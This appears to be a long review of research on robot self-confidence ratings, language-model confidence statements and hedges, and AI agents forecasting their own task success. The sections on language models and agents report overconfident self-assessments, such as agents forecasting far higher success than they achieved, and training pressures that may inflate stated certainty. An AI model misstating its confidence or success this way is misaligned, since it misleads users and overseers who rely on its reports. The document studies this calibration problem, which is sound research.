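A robot can also report how often it has succeeded in tests, without converting a Q-value. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people use these success rates for robots that run on general-purpose models and attempt many household tasks on request. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. For each of 16 tasks, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, a likely way for it to fail, its past success rate on a similar task, and a way it had failed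 at that similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

People reported more trust and confidence when the success rate was higher. They also valued descriptions of failures, and they wanted both the robot's own estimate and results from real tests. Unlike a percentage, a description can help people prepare for a specific failure, for example by standing ready to catch a vase that the robot may drop.

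The researchers presented real test results as the robot's estimates, so these were more accurate than a robot's own forecasts are likely to be. Even real results can be imprecise when there are few of them. If a robot succeeds in four out of five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Participants only reported how they felt about the robot, so the study does not show whether they would have handed over a task when the estimated chance of success was 80% and kept it when the estimate was 20%.

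Research on reward explanations has the same gap. The experiments on Q-values, reward bars and reward forecasts measured ratings, understanding or predictions, but none measured whether people accepted an agent's good decisions and rejected its bad ones.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) measured people's decisions, but with a system that limits their options instead of explaining them. Participants played a game about containing wildfires, and an AI agent narrowed the actions they could choose from at each step. At the best setting, they earned 29.65% more reward than people who played alone and 2.31% more than the agent alone. The agent alone therefore earned about 27% more than unaided people, so most of the gain could have come from steering participants towards its choices. Since participants also did slightly better than the agent, they seem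 to have added something when they chose among the actions left to them.

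## A robot that rates its expected reward before the task

In research at the University of Colorado Boulder, a robot rates its expected reward before it starts a task. It simulates the task many times, compares the simulated rewards with the minimum acceptable to the user, and reports a label from "very bad" to "very good". *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether people use this label to decide when to let the robot drive itself. The experiments on Q-values and reward bars did not measure whether people let a robot act.

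The rating is one part of a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) defines self-confidence as a system's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals, allowing for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. In an earlier approach, human experts had to specify in advance how confident a machine should be in each situation. FaMSeC instead calculates confidence from information the robot already produces when it plans.

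### Five factors

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain the framework with the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor has to decide whether to send the truck, and five factors affect how confident the truck should be:

- Alignment with the user's intent: does the truck's goal match what the supervisor wants, such as how much delay is acceptable to avoid the gang?
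- Model and data validity: do the truck's assumptions about the roads and the gang match reality?
- Solver quality: can its planning program find a good enough plan with the computing power available?
- Expected outcome: how well is the plan likely to turn out?
- Historical performance: what happened on similar deliveries, by this truck or others?

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for only two of these, expected outcome and solver quality. They measure solver quality by comparing the truck's planner with a trusted one. On a small road network, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner. On a larger network, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did much worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead.

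The expected outcome is only as reliable as the plan behind it. In one example, the researchers gave the truck an unfinished plan for a network with several escape routes. Every simulated run ended with a negative reward, so the truck gave itself the lowest possible score. The score was correct for that plan, but a supervisor who saw only the score might think the roads were the problem when the truck needed more time to plan.

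### From simulated runs to a label

To calculate the expected outcome, the robot records the total reward z from each simulated run and compares it with the minimum acceptable reward, z*. It then calculates two averages over all the runs:

U = average of (z − z*), counting runs below the minimum as 0

L = average of (z* − z), counting runs above the minimum as 0

In its simplest form, the score is:

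score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score is +1 if every run beats the minimum and −1 if every run falls short. Conlon and colleagues call a score below −0.75 "very bad", −0.75 to −0.25 "bad", −0.25 to 0.25 "fair", 0.25 to 0.75 "good" and anything higher "very good".

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 for falling into a crater and loses 1 for each move. In 80 of 100 simulated runs, it reaches the goal in 20 moves and ends with +80. In the other 20, it falls into a crater almost at once and ends with about −100. With a minimum of 0, the calculation is:

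U = 0.8 × 80 = 64

L = 0.2 × 100 = 20

score = (64 − 20) / (64 + 20) = 0.52, or "good"

If the user requires at least 50 points, U falls to 24 and L rises to 30, so the score is −0.11, or "fair". With a minimum of 70, the score is −0.62, or "bad". The robot and its simulated runs are the same in all three cases, so an operator needs to know the minimum to interpret the label.

U − L is the average reward minus the minimum, so the score is positive whenever the average reward exceeds the minimum. Dividing by U + L cancels the units. Unlike a Q-value, the score therefore stays the same if the designer rescales the rewards and the minimum together.

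The robot in the example succeeds 80% of the time but scores 0.52, so the score is not a probability. The score can also fail to distinguish a rare, large loss from a frequent, small one. A robot with an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5 scores 0.67, and so does one with a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 198. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. For tasks that either succeed or fail, they describe a version that uses only the odds of success, which lets researchers compare the predicted chances with real outcomes.

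### Printed equations that rule out the lowest labels

The 2022 paper by Conlon and colleagues prints a different formula. It divides the average contribution of rewards above the minimum by that of rewards below it, without measuring either from the minimum or reversing the sign of the losses. It then converts this ratio into a score:

score = 2 / (1 + e^ratio) − 1

The experiment used a minimum of 0, so the lower average was always negative and the ratio could never be above 0. The score therefore could not fall below 0, which is "fair". The table applies both formulas to the example robot, with different numbers of successful runs.

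| Successful runs out of 100 | 2024 formula | 2022 equations as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.88, very good | 1.00, very good |
| 80 | 0.52, good | 0.92, very good |
| 50 | −0.11, fair | 0.38, good |
| 20 | −0.67, bad | 0.10, fair |
| 0 | −1.00, very bad | 0.00, fair |

The printed equations would give a rating of "fair" to a robot that always fell into a crater. But Conlon and colleagues report that robots with calculated ratings did show "bad" and "very bad", so their software presumably used a different formula. The error probably doesn't affect their results, but it prevents readers from working out how likely a robot labelled "good" was to succeed.

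### Who drives the robot

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to get a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task, and they could switch between steering and self-driving at any time. Their map showed only the area around the robot and the places it had explored. Falling into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push a self-driving robot into a neighbouring square.

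Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a bonus payment. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Steering the robot for 30 moves, about the length of the grid, would leave 2 points, the same as aborting. Letting the robot drive all the way would leave, on average, 5 points times its chance of success, so it was better than steering or aborting when that chance was above 40%.

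The researchers randomly assigned each participant to robots that gave either informed reports, based on 100 simulated runs, or reports with a randomly picked label. They also randomly assigned each participant to robots that either drove well or made a random move half the time. They didn't tell participants which kind of robot they had. Every participant also did some tasks without reports.

Failures were less common with informed reports than with no report (χ² = 19.8, p < .0001). Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22 for this association, on a scale from 0 to 1, but calculating it from their χ² and the 904 tasks gives √(19.8 / 904) = 0.15. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

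Participants also aborted more often when they had a report. Aborting a task that would have failed saves 2 points, but aborting one that the robot would have completed alone loses 3. Conlon and colleagues analysed outcomes rather than points, so it isn't clear whether the reports led to better decisions overall.

Some of the informed reports may also have been too optimistic. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its plan. If so, a robot that made random moves half the time would have reported the prospects of a robot that drove much better.

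Informed reports did not significantly increase self-reported trust. The p-values were .06 for trust in the robot's capability and .25 for trust in its reliability, even with one-sided tests for an increase. The abstract nevertheless mentions "small increases in self-reported trust". How well the robot drove had a much larger effect, about one standard deviation on both measures.

Conlon and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the robot's driving and ignored the quality of its reports. Alternatively, the robot's good ratings may have raised trust and its bad ones lowered it. Participants filled in the questionnaire only after a group of tasks, so these changes could have cancelled out.

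### People seemed to follow random ratings too

To measure trust through behaviour, Conlon and colleagues compared how many moves the robot and the participant each made:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

The reward is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant makes 10, the reward is 0.5.

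Participants gave the robot less control when its rating was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better (p < .0001). With informed reports alone, they again gave it less control under the two lowest labels than under the two highest. Participants sometimes still let the robot drive for part of the task when its rating was poor.

Conlon and colleagues also found that people tended to follow the report "regardless of its accuracy". This is the most important result for trust, because it suggests that people relied on the label without being able to tell whether it was accurate. If the label were random, someone could leave the robot alone among craters after a "very good", or do work the robot could have done after a "very bad".

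The evidence for this is limited because the statistical test combined informed and random reports. Judging from the sample sizes, about 333 tasks had random reports and about 285 had informed ones. If people had followed only the informed reports, the combined data could still have shown a difference between labels. A separate test of the random reports would have shown whether people followed those too. Conlon and colleagues also left random reports out of their test of failures, so they did not establish whether misleading ratings caused more failures.

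Even so, participants had little chance to discover that a report was random. Each saw reports on only about four tasks, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants had 50 trials to learn from. Also, participants who steered around the craters never found out whether the robot would have hit them.

### Deciding whether to send the truck

For his 2019 doctoral thesis, Brett Israelsen tested ratings in a simpler decision by asking 255 people to supervise the doughnut truck. For each of 40 deliveries, they saw a map and either sent the truck or cancelled. Some also saw the truck's rating of its expected outcome, its solver quality or both. All participants earned credit for successful deliveries and received a heavy penalty if the gang caught the truck or a light one for cancelling.

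*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reports that showing people either rating, or both, strongly improved their total scores. The effect was weaker on self-reported trust and negligible on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues (2024) report that people who saw both ratings did significantly better than the other groups.

This is better evidence that ratings improve decisions, because the score penalised cancelled deliveries as well as captures. But the task favoured the ratings, because supervisors could not drive the truck themselves and could do well by sending it when its rating was high and cancelling when it was low. The study also had no misleading ratings, so it could not show whether people would notice them.

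Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the delivery task was difficult. But an average can't show whether trust changed with the truck's ability from one delivery to the next.

### Why the rating goes stale, and how to update it

A rating given before the task depends on what the robot knows at that moment. Suppose debris then falls and cuts the example robot's chance of success from 80% to 40%, with the same rewards. Its score should fall from 0.52 to −0.30, or "bad", but the operator would still see the original rating of "good". Conlon and colleagues warned in 2022 that an outdated rating could lead people to push a robot beyond its abilities.

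Constantly repeating the simulations takes a lot of computing, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, proposed repeating them only when something surprising happens. The robot saves the predictions from its first set of simulations and compares them with what it observes at each step. It then calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the robot expects to be 5 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If it is at 4.5 metres, the index is 0.32, which is unremarkable. If it is at 4 metres, the index is 0.046. That is below a threshold of 0.05, so a robot using that threshold would run new simulations from its current position and report a new rating.

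Conlon and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery robot that chose among three destinations, using 100 deliveries for each method and setting. When the obstacles stayed where the robot expected, updating its ratings gave no advantage over rating the destinations once. When the obstacles moved during the trip, the robot that updated its ratings made significantly more deliveries. The robot used the ratings itself, without a human operator.

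*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) measured how long it takes to update the robot's rating. A simulated wheeled robot aimed to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving. Checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds, while each new rating took about 46 seconds, even with only ten simulated runs. The 60 seconds did not include time spent on new ratings, but an operator in an emergency would have to wait for them. A higher threshold produced more frequent updates and more accurate ratings, but took more computing time.

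"Accurate" here meant close to the ratings the robot would have produced by running new simulations at every step. If the robot's model of the world is wrong, the simulated ratings can be wrong too. The printed formula cannot give a confidence below 0.5, yet the researchers report that confidence fell almost to zero when a wall blocked the robot's path.

A robot that updates its rating only after a surprise can also leave the rating too low. If the example robot gets past the craters, its chance of success may rise from 80% to nearly 100%. But most of its simulated runs also got past them, so this isn't a surprise and the operator still sees the old rating.

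Other researchers have tried to correct a robot's self-assessment with evidence from outside its original model. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, trained a second model to evaluate the original model's assessments. In tests with a simulated navigation task and a robot arm, the second model calibrated the assessments as well as standard methods and achieved very high discrimination, even when the original assessments had much less. *iAm.md* (2026) describes a system that writes checks on whether a robot can carry out a request and revises them when an attempt shows that an assumption was false.

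Operators also have to notice when a rating changes. A robot that reports only after a surprise could alert them with a sound, so they would not have to keep watching a gauge as the drivers in fog did. Conlon and colleagues have shown how this might work with a human supervisor, but a small demonstration is not enough to tell whether updates improve people's decisions. If people follow random ratings as readily as the group's 2022 experiment suggests, a false alarm could make them take control from a robot that was doing well.

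## Language models that state how sure they are

When a language model writes "I'm 90% sure", it generates that statement in the same way as its answer. It usually hasn't calculated the figure, whereas the robots in Conlon and colleagues' experiments calculated their ratings from simulated runs. Other ways of getting a confidence from a language model can give very different figures for the same answer.

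### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of the chosen token is the most direct source of a confidence score, but it measures how likely the model was to write that token, not how likely the token is to be right.

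A developer can also measure consistency by asking the same question several times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. The two remaining sources are a percentage that the model states and a verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Both reflect what the model has learned to write in such a situation, and they need not match its internal probabilities.

Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter was born and the model answers "Lyon". The model is right on 60% of such questions.

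| Source of confidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Lyon" as the first word | 45% |
| Ten repeated answers | 8 name Lyon (80%) |
| Stated percentage | "I'm 95% sure" |
| Verbal hedge | "I believe it was Lyon" |

The probability of the model's exact words is low partly because the model could have worded the same answer differently, for example by starting with "He was born in Lyon". Asking the model repeatedly and counting the answers that mean the same thing avoids this problem, but a model that has learned a false birthplace may repeat it every time. The stated 95% is far too high, and readers will disagree about what "I believe" means.

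Developers can make word probabilities more informative by changing the question. In a multiple-choice test, each answer is a single letter, so the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. For other questions, developers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods. It cites earlier research in which stated confidence was less accurate than these internal probabilities, but chatbot users normally see only the text, not the probabilities.

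### Highlighting doubtful code

Some programming tools have shown users word probabilities by highlighting the least probable parts of a model's code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether this helps programmers find mistakes. They gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short tasks. Each task came with a flawed solution from the model Codex, which participants had ten minutes to correct.

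Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a probability below about 0.69, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To find the tokens people were likely to edit, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code and marked every token that at least four out of six had changed. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

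| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights (p = .003). The edit highlights' speed advantage over no highlights could be due to chance (p = .066), as could the differences in tests passed (p = .145). The probability highlights had no detectable benefit.

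In one task, the code had to convert a number to base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The edit highlights marked only that "0", while the probability highlights marked several correct words, including "if", "else" and "return". A low probability often means that the code could have continued in several acceptable ways. For example, a model naming a new variable has many good options, so each one has a low probability.

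The highlights seem to have changed what programmers did only when they pointed to plausible mistakes. Programmers left 74% of the low-probability tokens unchanged when these were highlighted and 77% when they were not. For the tokens likely to need editing, the figures were 35% and 54%.

The comparison favoured the edit highlights, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code and make more mistakes. Even in this comparison, the highlights missed an error, and users get no warning of errors that aren't highlighted. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in a rare case that the tests did not cover.

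### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from its explanation alone. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of 301 participants in the United States then read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

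In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. The table compares how well the models' internal probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers, whose estimates were only slightly better than guessing. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the readers' expected calibration error was about 0.29. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better.

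Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A reader used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence closely tracked the phrases. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations, which were typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with no explanation.

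Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated than those of people who had read the usual explanations. The estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with strong evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate evidence for PaLM 2. But every participant saw a mixture of matching and mismatched phrases, so the study did not test a system whose wording always matched.

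Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Across both experiments, they were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which scored 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, knowing when to doubt the AI did little to help people who had no better answer, though it could be more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

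### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from what appeared to be an AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chosen the questions so that exactly half the answers were right.

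One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges appeared at random, regardless of whether the answer was right. The figures are estimates from Kim and colleagues' statistical models.

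| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – | – |

People who saw first-person hedges were significantly less likely to agree with the AI, and more likely to be right, than people who saw no hedges. They also had less confidence in the AI's answers and were less willing to use it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the four measures.

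These results do not establish that first-person hedges reduce reliance more than impersonal ones. The two groups that saw hedges differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system. Within each group, comparing hedged with unhedged answers shows a larger drop in agreement for the impersonal hedge, from 85% to 71%. The drop with the first-person hedge, from 80% to 73%, was not significant.

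Because the hedges were random, they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Disagreeing at random would not have helped, because the AI was right half the time. Accuracy could rise only if people got better at finding the wrong answers, probably by checking them. In the first-person group, an estimated 34% searched the internet themselves when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it did not.

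An additional analysis by Kim and colleagues shows what the hedges cost as well as what they gained.

| Share of people who answered correctly | No hedge on the answer | Hedge on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, AI right | 92% | 89% |
| First-person group, AI wrong | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, AI right | 95% | 83% |
| Impersonal group, AI wrong | 33% | 48% |

With an AI that is right half the time, the gains slightly outweigh the losses. If the same changes occurred with an AI that is right 90% of the time, impersonal hedges placed at random would lower people's accuracy by about 12 points on the 90% of answers that are right and raise it by 15 points on the 10% that are wrong. Overall, accuracy would fall by about nine points. A more accurate system therefore has to hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong.

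The hedges also left much of the over-reliance in place. When the AI was wrong, people working without it were right 65% of the time, much more often than either group was when shown a hedge. Some participants thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the system seem more human, rather than to tell them anything about the answer.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it began "I would answer it's", even though that phrase doesn't express certainty. Nearly all the rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between them mean little.

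### Quiz teams that rarely used the percentage

People who see percentages from several AI systems must also decide which one to believe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built by different entrants. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence percentage and an explanation, and chose a final answer.

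Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the agents' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%, so the teams beat the AI, which few people in the income experiments did. The organizers had made this easier by choosing questions on which people and AI had different strengths.

The percentages seem to have contributed little. Gor and colleagues report that confidence did not strongly predict whether a team would switch to an agent's answer, and that the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, an agent with 95% confidence agreed with the team's answer, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The team preferred the second agent's citation,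 switched to its answer and was right.

An author with experience of quiz tournaments also watched the recordings and noted why teams chose their answers. Agreement between the agents was the most common reason, followed by the players' own knowledge. Confidence was the reason for about 2% of the choices, or roughly 11 cases. Only about half of those choices were right, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

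Ignoring the percentages may have been sensible, because when people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the agents' confidence was hardly better than chance. The entrants had built their agents separately, so 90% from one did not necessarily mean the same as 90% from another. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

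Teams found agreement more persuasive, but it could also mislead them. When both agents gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When one agent shared a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%).

Explanations were also an imperfect guide. Ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was predicted whether the agent was right, but people's choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and words that matched the question. The exception was citing evidence from the question, which was among the best predictors of both the agent's correctness and people's choices.

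In another part of the game, agents could answer without approval, and teams could silence an agent before a question. Teams based this decision mainly on the agent's recent accuracy. One team silenced an agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Gor and colleagues estimate that silencing agents earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving them active would have. However, the teams often acted too late.

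Gor and colleagues did not vary confidence or explanations at random, so they cannot show that either caused teams to switch. Agents may have written better explanations for questions that were easier for them. The results also come from skilled players who saw the agents perform over many questions, so they had more information for judging the agents than a typical chatbot user has.

### How far the stated figures can be trusted

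The quiz agents show that a percentage from a fairly recent system can be a poor guide in difficult cases, but we cannot infer from them how well calibrated today's language models are in general. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Some agents also called a model several times to produce an answer and adjust its confidence, so their percentages were not simply what a model had stated.

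Older research summarized by Kim and colleagues found that language models were often overconfident and that their hedges corresponded poorly to their errors. That may no longer be true, because a model's accuracy and how it expresses doubt both depend on its training. A user can't assume that a current model's "90%" is still too high, or that the overconfidence is gone in a more capable model.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model may sound more certain than its internal probabilities justify. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also generate text that supports whatever answer it has just given, much as people find new merits in a choice after making it. They did not test either suggestion in their experiments.

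### Rewarding an honest percentage

If developers reward a model only for right answers, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. One remedy is to include the Brier score as a penalty. This score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that states 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. A confident error therefore lowers the reward much more than a cautious one.

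Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% will have an average score of:

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

Stating 90% gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the model states q, the average score is:

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part does not depend on the stated figure, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true chance gives the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain gap between the stated percentage and the outcome. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then have an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate.

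The Brier score also takes discrimination into account. The three systems compared at the start are each right in 70 cases out of 100. The one that gives every decision 70% scores 0.21, although its calibration error is zero. The one that gives half its decisions 90% and half 60% scores slightly better, 0.205, because its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones a little. The one that gives 100% to right decisions and 99% to wrong ones scores 0.29, despite its perfect AUC.

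The Brier score is not enough as a reward on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0%. Developers can prevent this by also rewarding correctness. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

For the answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
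|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest figure again has the highest average reward, p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence now earns nothing.

In training, the model answers each question several times, each time stating its confidence as a percentage. A program compares each answer with the known correct one and calculates a reward. Training then makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Over many questions, this should push the stated percentages towards the model's actual accuracy, as far as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't tell them apart, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time.

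The method requires questions whose answers a program can check. A model could learn to state accurate percentages for trivia or arithmetic and still be overconfident about legal advice, where the right answer may be disputed or take years to emerge. The reward also applies only to the percentage, so it does not shorten long explanations. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, long explanations made readers more confident without helping them judge the answer.

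## AI agents that predict whether they will finish a task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report, search the program for the cause, edit several files and deliver the changes as a patch. A forecast of an agent's success has to cover the whole process, not just one answer.

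### Why success on a long task is harder to forecast

Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete 10 steps without an error 74% of the time, but 50 steps only 22% of the time. Agents that repair their mistakes do better, but an early mistake can also mislead an agent about everything that follows. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an agent that picks the wrong tool early can end up highly confident in a completely wrong result. Tools also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as when a website doesn't respond or returns bad data.

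Often no one can say whether a single step was right, because many routes can lead to the goal. Two programmers, for example, may fix the same bug in different files. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore argues that a forecast should be judged only by how the task turns out. The outcome can also vary between attempts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents five times on each task and found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

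Before a task starts, a forecast can help the user decide whether to delegate it. During the work, it can help them decide whether to stop the agent, and afterwards, whether to accept the result or check it. Conlon and colleagues' robots assessed their chances of success beforehand by simulating the task. A coding agent usually has no simulator, so researchers mostly ask a language model for the chance of success as a percentage.

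### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates made at all three moments, using 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems. A typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and other agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success.

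Before the first agent started work, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything. It gave estimates when the first agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch. In a variant of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The estimating agents never saw the results of the tests that decided whether a patch was correct.

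| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE (before / after / after a search for bugs) | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |
| AUC (before / after / after a search for bugs) | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

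Every average estimate in the table is far above the true success rate. Before starting work, the agents based on Gemini 3 Pro predicted 99% success on average, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. After finishing, they predicted 77%, but only 22% of the patches were right.

These forecasts scored worse than predicting each model's overall success rate for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks, so a constant forecast of 35% would have had a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, where lower is better. The best of the estimates made before or after the work scored 0.31 for that model. The other two models' estimates also scored worse than their constant forecasts.

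### Reading the patch did not help

For all three models, estimates made after reviewing a finished patch were slightly worse at separating successes from failures than estimates made from the task alone, even though the reviewing agent has more information. With 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference has the same direction in all three models, but three independent comparisons would agree by chance a quarter of the time.

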